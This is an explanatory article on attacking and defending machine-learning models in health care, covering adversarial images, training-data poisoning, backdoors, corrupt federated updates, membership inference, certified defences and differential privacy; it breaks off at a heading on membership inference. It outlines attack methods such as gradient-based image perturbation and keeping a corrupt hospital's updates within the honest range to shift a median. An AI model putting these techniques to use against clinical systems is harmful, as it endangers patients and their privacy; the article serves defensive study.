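# Protecting machine-learning models in health data systems against manipulation and data leakage

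## How learned models in health care can be attacked and defended

A learned model in health care is a program that estimates something about a patient, such as whether a chest radiograph shows pneumonia, using patterns that a training procedure found in earlier patients' records. Hospitals and device makers use such models to read images, and insurers use them to check claims. Because the model's rules come from data instead of being written by hand, it has security weaknesses that ordinary software mostly lacks. Someone who can alter the data can change how the model behaves, and it is sometimes possible to infer what the data contained by observing that behaviour.

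Learned models in health care are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, poisoning and leakage. An adversarial input has been deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make a trained model give a wrong answer. Poisoning means corrupting the training data or training updates so that the finished model misbehaves. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model errs only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. The best-studied form of leakage is membership inference, which means working out from a model's outputs whether a given person's record was in its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives the current version of the vocabulary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for these terms. It classifies attacks chiefly by whether they happen during training or after deployment, and by what the attacker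 wants, knows and controls.

### From the archive to the clinic and back

Suppose ten hospitals use federated learning to train a pneumonia detector on 100,000 chest radiographs from 60,000 patients. The radiographs never leave the hospitals. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends only the resulting changes to the model, called updates, to a coordinator. The coordinator merges the updates into one shared model and sends it back for the next round. The hospitals retrain the detector every year, and their clinicians query it during ordinary work.

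First, each hospital collects old radiographs from its archive, and a radiologist, or a program that searches the written reports, labels each one as pneumonia or not. Anyone with permission to edit the images or labels can poison the data at this stage. Checking the labels is not enough to detect the clean-label poisoning that Vassilev and colleagues also describe, in which the attacker alters training images but leaves every label correct.

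Training gives attackers further routes. The coordinator sees updates but not records, so a compromised hospital can send a corrupt update directly instead of doctoring images. The network that training starts from can also be compromised. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) observed in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that nearly all of the most successful published systems for medical images began from one of a few networks already trained by others on everyday photographs. A hospital that downloads such a network also takes on whatever its supplier, or someone upstream of the supplier, put into it.

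The hospitals then validate the model on radiographs they kept out of training. Many of the 60,000 patients contribute more than one image, so the hospitals have to divide the data by patient. If they divide it by image, the same patient's images end up in both the training and validation sets, and the score is too high. Validation catches crude poisoning, which makes the model worse at everything, but it is poor at catching a backdoor because the held-out images contain no trigger and the model performs normally on them.

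When the model is released, every hospital receives a full copy, and leakage becomes a concern. Federated learning keeps the records in place, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that a model can reveal information about its training data even when the training itself kept that data confidential. The harm depends on who is in the data. Learning that someone's record was used to train the pneumonia detector shows only that the person once had a chest radiograph at one of ten hospitals, whereas learning the same about a model trained on patients with a rare disease reveals the person's diagnosis.

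Daily use is where adversarial inputs arrive. The usual formal definition, which Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, apply to medical images, takes an image x with true label y and a model f, and asks for a small change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

The bars measure the size of the change, usually as the largest change to any single pixel, and r is the maximum size the attacker is allowed. (Most authors write ε for this bound, but ε has another meaning in privacy research.) To find δ, the attacker repeatedly adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, trimming the total change back to within r each time. Random noise of the same size almost never has the same effect as δ.

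When hospitals retrain a model, the past year's radiographs become training data. If an image misled the model and a busy clinician accepted the wrong reading, that image can enter the training data with the wrong label. Documented poisoning attacks outside medicine have tended to exploit this kind of retraining. Vassilev and colleagues describe attempts on Gmail's spam filter and on VirusTotal, a shared service for identifying malicious software. In both cases, the attackers submitted their samples after the model was released and relied on the operators to keep updating it. Hospitals face a dilemma because retraining exposes a model to poisoning but also helps it adapt to drift, a change over time in the patients, equipment or records it handles that involves no attacker.

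### Who would attack, and why

In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), a policy article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues made the early argument that health care is a likely target for adversarial attacks. The article is now part of the subject's history. It appeared only a year after US regulators cleared the first autonomous diagnostic system, and its statement that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care describes the situation only as of March 2019.

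Finlayson and colleagues based their case on motive and opportunity. For motive, they pointed to American medical billing, where fraud already cost about $250 billion a year by the estimate they cite, and where providers routinely tailor their claims to the payer's software. Often every code in a claim is true, but the provider has chosen codes the software will accept. For example, the website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tended to reject that combination, and to bill instead for component conditions such as hypertension. Finlayson and colleagues expected providers to start tailoring images in the same way once insurers demanded algorithmic proof before paying. A company could also commit research fraud by altering the scans taken after treatment, if its drug trial depended on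 a model's reading of them.

They argued that two features of medicine give attackers an opportunity. Hospital software is slow and expensive to update, so a known flaw can go unfixed for years. Even specialists often disagree about the right answer, so a human reviewer has little reason to object when an attacker alters only borderline cases.

A billing fraudster gains little by fooling the ten hospitals' pneumonia detector while it only advises clinicians. If an insurer began to accept its output as proof of pneumonia, fraudsters would have more to gain, even if the model stayed the same. The insurer could also have its own motive for manipulation. The 2018 preprint by Finlayson and colleagues describes a hypothetical payer that alters mildly positive retinal images to avoid covering surgery. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, an experiment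 on text models, names drug companies and healthcare providers among those who might exploit such weaknesses.

A grievance or a bribe is enough to motivate an insider, who already has the permissions an outsider would have to steal. *Rebirth of Distributed AI*, a review of digital health research, repeats an estimate that medical records are worth 10 to 20 times as much as credit-card data. But a thief who wants records in bulk would probably take them from the archive, because extracting information from the model is slow and produces errors. Membership inference is more useful to someone interested in one particular person.

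### What an attacker knows and can touch

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the target system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and Vassilev and colleagues classify it as a white-box attack.

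The 2018 experiments by Finlayson and colleagues show how much an attacker's knowledge of a model can matter. They trained a classifier to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest radiographs, and it was right on 94.9% of unaltered test images. Under a white-box attack with changes too small to see, it was right on none. When they instead built the altered images against a separate model they had trained, the original classifier got 15.1% right. The same procedure reduced accuracy to 37.9% for a classifier of skin lesions and 0.01% for one of retinal photographs, so the effect of not knowing the parameters varied greatly with the type of image. They called this a black-box attack, but by NIST's definitions it is closer to gray-box, because the substitute model shared the target's architecture.

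An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge. In the ten-hospital example, a radiographer can alter an image on its way to the model, and an annotator can alter labels. A systems administrator at one hospital can alter that hospital's updates and also holds a full copy of the model, which gives white-box knowledge of the parameters but not of the other nine hospitals' data. A software supplier can alter the training code. Someone with a stolen clinician's password can only query the model, but that may be enough, since recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to produce a working adversarial input, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A backdoor requires more access than most attacks because the attacker must plant the trigger during training and later present it to the model.

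Real attackers may not use any of the mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector could not classify with confidence and found 100 adversarial ones, made by cropping, masking and blurring.

### Defences during development and in operation

Developers can build some protections into a model, and operators can put others around it.

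| Stage | Defence | How it works | Aimed at | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Data checks | Staff and software look for odd images, doubtful labels and files of unknown origin | Poisoning | Staff time; subtle samples get through |
| Development | Adversarial training | The model trains on inputs altered to mislead it | Adversarial inputs | Lower clean accuracy, much more computing |
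| Development | DP-SGD | Training clips each record's influence and adds noise | Membership inference | Lower accuracy |
| Operation | Input screening | Software flags or cleans suspicious images before the model sees them | Adversarial inputs, triggers | False alarms; lost detail |
| Operation | Access limits | Log-ins, query caps and less detailed answers | Leakage, black-box attacks | Inconvenience to clinicians |
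| Operation | Monitoring and rollback | Staff track errors and restore an earlier version | Poisoning, drift | Continuous upkeep |

Adversarial training turns the attacker's search into part of the lesson. In the form that Dong and colleagues give, the developer looks for model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where L is the model's error on an image. The inner step finds the worst permitted alteration of each training image, and the outer step adjusts the model to do well even there. The expense is plain from the formula, because the attacker's whole search runs again for every batch of images. DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy, which is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a training procedure produces.

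Input screening poses a problem specific to medicine, because a filter that smooths away an attacker's faint changes can also smooth away a faint lesion. Dong and colleagues warn that the region of a medical image that matters for diagnosis often covers only a few pixels. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues proposed an operational measure that leaves the image unchanged. The imaging device would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, at the moment of capture, and an investigator could later check the file that reached the model against it to detect tampering in between. The hash would not reveal earlier tampering, such as a patterned sticker on the lens, a possibility that the 2018 preprint had already raised.

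### Measuring attack and defence

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered data. Robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs altered by a specific attack at a specific strength, and it cannot be interpreted unless both are reported. Attack success is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

Suppose the ten hospitals test their detector on 1,000 radiographs from patients whose data was not used in training, and it classifies 900 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker then alters every image within some limit r. The detector now classifies 540 correctly, all of which it also classified correctly before the attack, so its robust accuracy against this attack is 54%. The attack turned 360 of the 900 correct answers into wrong ones, a success rate of 40%. Some authors would instead count all 460 wrong answers out of 1,000 and report a success rate of 46%, so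 comparing success rates between papers requires checking the denominator each one used.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Researchers use it to measure both diagnosis, where a high value is good, and privacy attacks, where the hospitals would like a value near 0.5. If the detector scores a pneumonia image above a clear one 95% of the time, its diagnostic AUC is 0.95. If a membership-inference attack scores a training patient above an outsider 60% of the time, the attack's AUC is 0.60. Because AUC is an average, an attack with a value near 0.5 can still identify a few patients with near certainty.

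Accuracy can also stay high when AUC drops sharply. As a control, Finlayson and colleagues pasted pieces of ordinary radiographs onto their test images. The accuracy of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) classifier fell only from 94.9% to 92.1%, but its AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, little better than guessing. The test set probably contained few collapsed lungs, so a model that could barely distinguish them from other cases could still be right most of the time by answering "no".

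### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof is the strongest support a defence can have, but it holds only under its assumptions. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a prediction cannot change under any attack of a stated kind, up to a stated size. A certificate for small pixel changes does not cover rotation, and Finlayson and colleagues noted that rotating an image to a carefully chosen angle can also fool a model. Proofs are also scarce, and Vassilev and colleagues say that most defences are used because they appear to work.

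The evidence for those defences comes from laboratory tests, which cover only the attacks that somebody tried. Vassilev and colleagues describe one pair of researchers who bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and a later team who designed adaptive attacks and broke 13 published defences. A defence that has faced only standard attacks therefore deserves much less trust than one that has survived attacks by people who knew how it worked. The medical evidence is lopsided. In *Security and Privacy in Machine Learning for Health Systems*, de Aguiar, Traina and Traina (2023) reviewed 40 papers and found 17 on attacks, 14 on defences and 9 on privacy. They searched for work on medical imaging, so their count is of little use for judging research on laboratory values, billing codes or clinical notes.

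Observations of working systems, incident reports and surveys are closer to practice, but they include only what somebody noticed and was willing to report. This is a serious gap for adversarial inputs, because the changes are designed to be invisible and doctors already disagree on the borderline cases. A hospital that doesn't record a fingerprint of each image at capture could process altered radiographs for years and truthfully report no incidents.

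## Proven limits on altered inputs and poisoned training data

A certificate holds even if no one notices the attack, but researchers can often rule out only very small attacks this way.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing protects a finished model against altered images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the first tight guarantee for it. The software makes many copies of the incoming image, adds fresh Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve with standard deviation σ) to every pixel of every copy, and runs the ordinary classifier on all of them. The most common answer becomes the final answer. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The final answer then cannot change under any alteration smaller than

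R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The size of an alteration here is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose the ten hospitals' pneumonia detector uses σ = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and classifies 90% of the noisy copies of a radiograph as pneumonia. With only two classes, p_B is 0.1 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

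The proof works because the noise is much larger than the alteration, so the noisy copies of the original and altered images overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all classifiers with the same p_A, the one that loses the most votes when an attacker shifts the image by δ divides the space of images along a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its winning share falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which in the example stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below 0.32. Every other classifier with the same p_A keeps at least that share, so the guarantee holds for a network of any size or design. No larger radius can be guaranteed without further knowledge of the classifier, because for any alteration longer than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer.

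A radius of 0.32 is small. It covers a change of 82 grey levels out of 255 to one pixel, or of 8 levels to each of 100 pixels. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 greyscale image, it comes to about a third of one grey level per pixel. Changing every pixel by a single level, which nobody could see, produces an alteration of length 0.88, which is outside the certificate.

The hospital has only the image that arrived, which an attacker may have altered on the way. If the original is within 0.32 of that image, the certificate still guarantees that the model gives both the same answer, though that answer may be wrong.

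Certifying an image is slow because nobody can compute p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to put a lower bound on its share, which left at most a 0.1% chance of stating too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. At that speed, a department that reads 500 radiographs a day would need about 15 hours of computing to certify them. A faster mode uses 100 copies and takes 0.15 seconds per image, but it provides no radius, and it returned no prediction for 12% of the photographs. An attacker can make this happen far more often by crafting images on which the vote is nearly tied.

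More noise also allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier got 67% of unaltered photographs right, and 49% were both right and certified to a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.0, it got 44% right, and 12% were certified to a radius of 3.0.

Several newer methods require less computing. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used 10,000 copies per image in its experiments. Under Cohen and colleagues' formula, using 10,000 copies instead of 100,000 lowers the largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.25 from about 0.95 to 0.80, a modest loss for a tenth of the computing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula based on a simplified model of the classifier around each image, and reports a speed-up of nearly ten times. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second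 network to predict the result of the vote in one pass. It sets its safety margin using calibration images, so its reliability depends on how closely later images resemble them.

*LipNeXt* (2026) avoids noise by using networks whose output provably cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes, and it extends them to a billion parameters. It also argues that smoothing is unsuitable where security is critical because it produces false certificates, even at rates below 0.1%. That objection seems weak for a pneumonia detector, which will misread far more than one radiograph in a thousand without any attacker, and smoothing's computing time is the more serious obstacle.

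### Certificates on medical data

Medical applications are few and recent. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) adapts the guarantee to a model that answers written questions about medical images. It adds the noise only to the image, so the guarantee does not cover attacks that reword the question.

*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier uses of smoothing in medical imaging, one for outlining structures in images. The paper aims to certify a model's confidence instead of its answer. An attack can leave a diagnosis unchanged but raise the model's confidence from 60% to 95%, which matters if clinicians act on that confidence. The method sorts predictions into bins by confidence and bounds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. The bound is the gap on clean data, plus an allowance for small samples, plus L × R, where L is the fastest rate at which confidence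 changes with the image.

Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 medical image tasks at a radius of 0.1. Across their main networks, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins when the test images resembled the ones used to set it, and less often on three organ datasets where they differed. Drift produces the same kind of mismatch. The bound sometimes fails because the method approximates L from the model's behaviour at each image, without proving that confidence can't change faster nearby. The result is therefore better described as a careful estimate than as a true certificate, which would never fail.

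### The dispute over accuracy and robustness

Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that a robust model must sometimes give up accuracy on unaltered inputs, no matter how much data it is trained on. Their argument uses a toy data distribution.

In a toy example, each patient is ill (y = +1) or healthy (y = −1) with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in 95% of patients and −y in the rest. A hundred weak features each follow a bell curve centred on 0.3y with standard deviation 1, so each is a poor predictor on its own. A model that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time because their noise cancels out. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.6 can move the centre of each weak feature from 0.3y to −0.3y, which makes the averaging model wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack can only shrink the strong feature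 from 1 to 0.4 in size, so it keeps its sign, and a model that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Combining the features in a more sophisticated way doesn't help. On clean data, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones in about 5% of patients, and in those patients the weak features are right. A model with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong about only 1% of patients, so it has to follow the weak features in at least four out of five disagreements. Under attack, the features disagree in 95% of patients, and in those patients the strong feature is right. The same model follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases, so it is right about at most 19% of all patients. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and clean accuracy is 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p).

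In the toy distribution, the same measurements can come from an ill patient or a healthy one. Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the classes in real images may not overlap in this way. They examined four image datasets and found that images of different classes were at least 2r apart, for an r much larger than the changes attackers make in typical experiments. Under that condition, a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the closest member is both accurate and robust. An image starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. An attacker who moves it by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its assigned class stays the same.

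That rule requires every image in the class, including those nobody has collected. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs artificial tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and ordinary training reaches perfect clean accuracy, and argues that training may still be unable to find the robust classifier.

Separation between classes is also doubtful in parts of medicine. When two radiologists give the same borderline radiograph different labels, the distance between the classes at that point is zero. The trade-off between robustness and accuracy need not occur in every task, but a hospital has no proof that it can avoid one, and defended models tend to lose accuracy on unaltered inputs in laboratory tests.

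### Partition aggregation

Smoothing the input does not protect against poisoning, because it takes the trained model as given. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed a defence for the training data that also relies on a vote. If the ten hospitals could pool their 100,000 radiographs, a fixed rule would sort them into 100 groups of about 1,000. The rule would depend only on each image's own content, such as the sum of its pixel values. The developers would train a separate model on each group, and the 100 models would vote on every new radiograph.

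Each image that an attacker adds or removes affects one group and so changes at most one vote. If the models vote 80 to 20 for pneumonia, each vote that changes sides narrows the gap by two, and 30 changes produce a tie. The prediction therefore tolerates 30 added or removed images, or 29 if ties go to the other answer. Altering an existing image counts as a removal plus an addition, because the new version may land in a different group, so the same vote tolerates about 15 altered images. A 55 to 45 vote tolerates at most five additions or removals. The guarantee applies to any input, including one that carries a trigger, so it covers backdoors within the same limits.

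The drawback is that each model trains on only 1% of the data, which can greatly reduce accuracy. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs of everyday objects. When they trained 50 models on about 1,000 photographs each, the models averaged 56% accuracy individually and reached 70% by voting. Half of the test photographs were both classified correctly and certified against nine additions or removals of training photographs. With 250 models, voting accuracy fell to 56% and the corresponding certificate fell to five. More models allow larger certificates only while each one still has enough data to learn from. On handwritten digits, an easier task, 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each still reached 93% accuracy by voting, with a median certificate of 509.

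Protection sacrifices much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 1,000 models was 89% accurate, and its predictions for half of the test photographs were guaranteed to stay the same with up to 392 changed labels. This method could suit hospitals that trust their scanners but rely on outside annotators. It does not protect against clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters the images but not their labels.

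The basic certificate assumes that one bad label is always enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculated how many changed labels each model could withstand. On CIFAR-10, the median number of changed labels certified was up to 26.5% higher for 10 models with this calculation than for 1,000 models without it. The calculation is exact only for idealized networks of infinite width, so it doesn't apply directly to the networks hospitals use.

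Partitioned models may also resist far more poisoning in practice than anyone can prove. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which extends the method to models that write text, describes its certificates as conservative. In one test, the attacker manipulated 10% of the training data, enough to reach all 20 models in the vote, but the attack's success rate against one target still fell from 35.7% for a single model to 1.5% for the ensemble. Small datasets are harder to defend. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks that learn from linked records. When both labels and links were open to attack, the data could be split into only about 10 partitions, which left hardly any usable certificate against even one bad label or link. A rare-disease registry would probably have the same problem,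 because it would not have 1,000 patients for each model.

### Robust aggregation and its assumptions

In federated learning, the coordinator never sees the radiographs, so it can't sort them into groups. It can only choose how to combine the hospitals' updates. If nine hospitals send 0.10 for one of the model's parameters and a compromised hospital sends 5.0, the mean is 0.59, and the attacker could move it to any value by changing the number it sends. The median is 0.10, and so is the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging.

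The median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, whereas a rule named Krum compares whole updates. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, where n is the number of hospitals and f is the number of corrupt ones that the coordinator wants to tolerate. It then keeps only the update with the lowest total. With ten hospitals and f = 1, Krum counts seven neighbours, so in the example each honest hospital scores 0 and the compromised one scores 7 × 4.9², or about 168. Krum needs n ≥ 2f + 3 (Malkani, 2026, *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*), so it can tolerate up to three corrupt hospitals out of ten, but none out of four. ("Byzantine" is the term for a participant that may send anything.) All of these rules need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

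The proofs cover more than one convenient example. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, considered m participants with n records each, of which a fraction α are corrupt. For training problems with a single well-defined optimum, they showed that the error of the trimmed mean grows in proportion to

α/√n + 1/√(nm),

leaving aside constants, logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. No method can do better in this respect. The first term is the harm that the corrupt participants can do, and the second is ordinary sampling error. For ten hospitals with 10,000 radiographs each and one attacker, the terms are 0.001 and about 0.003, so the attacker would add less error than chance does.

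That result depends on assumptions about how updates vary. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under weaker assumptions, the error of the median and trimmed mean can exceed the best achievable error by a factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, that factor is 1,000.

The assumption that fits hospitals worst is that every participant's records come from the same population. Suppose the 5.0 came from an honest children's hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's. The coordinator receives the same ten numbers as before and cannot tell the two situations apart from them alone. The median is still 0.10, but the right average is now 0.59, and the median discards the only information about children.

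Differences between honest hospitals also make an attacker harder to detect. If nine honest hospitals send 0.0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, their median is 0.4. A corrupt tenth hospital can raise it to 0.45 by sending 0.6, which is within the honest range, and can push in the same direction in every round. When the honest hospitals all sent 0.10, it could not move the median. Krum has the same weakness, and *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that Krum's guarantee assumes that honest updates cluster tightly. Malkani cites theoretical work by Allouah and colleagues showing that when participants' data differ, robust rules can fail with well under half of the participants corrupt. One remedy is to average the updates in random groups before applying the robust rule, because the groups' averages differ less than the individual hospitals' updates. The coordinator then needs more than twice as many groups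 as corrupt hospitals. Ten hospitals in pairs make five groups, enough for two attackers, but four hospitals make only two, too few for even one.

Malkani measured which hospitals lose influence when none of them is attacking, using three medical datasets, each divided by the institution that collected the data. In the table, an influence of 1 means an equal share.

| Data | Participant that the median discounts most | Its influence | Score with plain mean | Score with median | Score with Krum |
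|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Switzerland, 6% of training data | 0.49 | 70.9 | 72.8 | Too few hospitals |
| Breast cancer survival, 6 regions | US South, 18% | 0.64 | 82.0 | 79.2 | 69.0 |
| Skin lesions, 6 centres | Largest centre, 53% | 0.48 | 49.6 | 44.3 | 23.2 |

The scores are accuracy for heart disease, the percentage of patient pairs ranked in the correct order of survival for breast cancer, and accuracy averaged over lesion types for skin. The discounted participant was the smallest in one dataset and the largest in another, because discounting depends on how far a participant's updates lie from the others'. Krum did badly on the breast cancer data partly because it favoured Canada, the smallest region, with 40 patients.

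Giving larger hospitals more weight creates another problem. The largest skin centre holds more than half of the images, so a median weighted by number of images reproduces that centre's update. When that centre attacked, the weighted median lost 25.1 points to the attack, while the unweighted median lost 3.8. Malkani also trained without the centre to separate this damage from the loss of its honest data.

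A robust rule can leave patients worse off than no defence. In one attack on the heart data, the corrupt hospital kept its updates within the normal spread. Accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital barely changed under the plain mean but fell by 9.5 points under the median. These results come from a single-author preprint that used simple linear models, so the exact losses may not carry over to deep networks. But the median and Krum single out unusual hospitals because of their arithmetic, regardless of the model.

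### Attacks outside the proofs

A certified radius of 0.32 doesn't cover many changes that hospital equipment makes by accident. Darkening an image of medium brightness by 1% produces an alteration of length 1.1, more than three times the radius, and rotating it by a few degrees changes the pixels along every edge. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites separate certificates for image transformations and for patches. The model's answer may or may not change under alterations larger than the certified radius, which attackers are free to make. *Position* (2025) states in its subtitle that certified robustness "does not (yet) imply model security".

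The radius isn't suited to measuring edits to records, because replacing one diagnosis code with another has no natural length. Counting the changed entries would make more sense. An earlier method that Levine and Feizi describe does this for images, and certifies a typical ImageNet photograph against changes to any 16 pixels. A patient's record might have only 40 entries, though, and changing one could legitimately change the diagnosis.

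Partition aggregation assumes that the groups are separate. If all 100 models start from the same downloaded network, tampering with that network could affect every vote, as could a faulty program that labels all the images. The certificate also covers only 30 images, very few compared with the 10,000 or so that each of the ten hospitals contributes. The hospitals could instead train one model each and let the ten models vote. An 8 to 2 vote would then survive two corrupt hospitals, whatever they did to their data, but each model would learn from only one hospital's patients.

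## Proven limits on what a model reveals about patients

Partition aggregation protects against a corrupt record by limiting how many votes it can change. Privacy can rest on a similar limit on how much one patient's record changes the model. If training would have produced nearly the same model without that record, nobody can learn much from the model about whether the record was in the data. Differential privacy defines "nearly the same" precisely.

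### The definition

Training is partly random, so the same records can lead to many different models, and differential privacy compares how probable they are. Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record, and S any set of possible finished models. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call M (ε, δ)-differentially private if

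Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and for every S. In words, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, with a small allowance δ. The factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 for ε = 8. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection.

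The allowance δ has to be very small. A procedure that published one randomly chosen radiograph out of 100,000, with the patient's name, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/100,000, yet it would harm a patient every time it ran. Abadi and colleagues therefore prefer a δ below one divided by the number of records.

The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the model's parameters, knows exactly how training worked, has outside information about the patient and controls all the other records. It also holds whatever people later do with the finished model, so clinicians can query a differentially private pneumonia detector a million times without using any more of the privacy budget.

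A model that meets the definition can still reveal something about a patient. If the detector learns that a certain shadow usually means tuberculosis, anyone holding a patient's radiograph can apply that knowledge to it, whether or not the patient contributed to the training data. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database, and its advice on judging such claims is in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

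### One step of DP-SGD

A neural network learns in small steps. For each record, the software computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change the model to reduce its error on that record. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of records and moves the parameters accordingly. One step of DP-SGD, as Abadi and colleagues describe it, goes like this:

1. The software picks a random batch, in which each record has the same small chance of appearing.
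2. It computes the gradient g of each record separately.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C, replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). Gradients shorter than C stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
5. It divides the result by the expected batch size and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, which reduces the error.

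Suppose a model has two parameters and the clipping limit C is 1. Three ordinary patients each have the gradient (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5, so clipping does not change them. A fourth patient has a lung disease that is new to the model, and a gradient of (−6, 8), whose length is 10. Without clipping, the four gradients add up to (−5.1, 9.2), and the fourth patient alone reverses the direction in which the first parameter moves. Clipping shrinks the fourth gradient to (−0.6, 0.8), and the sum becomes (0.3, 2.0). The fourth patient still affects the sum, but no patient can contribute a gradient longer than 1.

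Because of that ceiling, one record can change the sum by at most C, so noise proportional to C hides whether the record was included. With σ = 1, the noise would overwhelm the sum of the four gradients in the example, but it would barely affect the sum for a batch of 1,000 ordinary patients, whose gradients would add up to (300, 400).

Noise is a bigger problem in real networks because every parameter gets its own. With a million parameters and σ = 4, the noise vector has a length of about 4,000C, while the sum of 1,000 clipped gradients has a length of at most 1,000C. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and partly cancels out, but its size relative to the gradients is the main reason private models tend to be less accurate.

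The method also restricts the design of the network. Batch normalisation, a common component, rescales each image's values using the other images in the batch. One patient's record would therefore affect other patients' gradients, and clipping each patient's gradient would not fully limit that record's influence. *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy* (Ziller, Usynin and colleagues, 2021) presents software for hospital researchers that removes such components automatically.

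### Adding up the privacy loss

Each training step reveals a little about the patients, and a program called a privacy accountant calculates the total. Abadi and colleagues give an example that would suit the ten hospitals if they pooled their 100,000 radiographs. It uses batches of about 1,000, σ = 4, δ = 1/100,000 and 10,000 steps. For this training run, an older theorem for combining steps gives ε = 9.34, while the moments accountant, which Abadi and colleagues developed, gives ε = 1.26.

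At any one step, the noise may make the record's presence look more or less likely, so the possible losses partly cancel. The methods differ because the older theorem uses only a worst-case bound for each step, whereas the moments accountant tracks the distribution of losses, including this cancellation.

A lower ε from better accounting doesn't make a model leak less. In *That which we call private*, Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) analysed one model in three ways and obtained values of ε of 125, 12.3 and 1, all of them correct upper limits. A hospital that compares two products by their ε should therefore check that both developers used similar accounting. According to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), the older theorem gives a lower total than the newer moments accountant when the total budget is very small.

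### What ε means for membership inference

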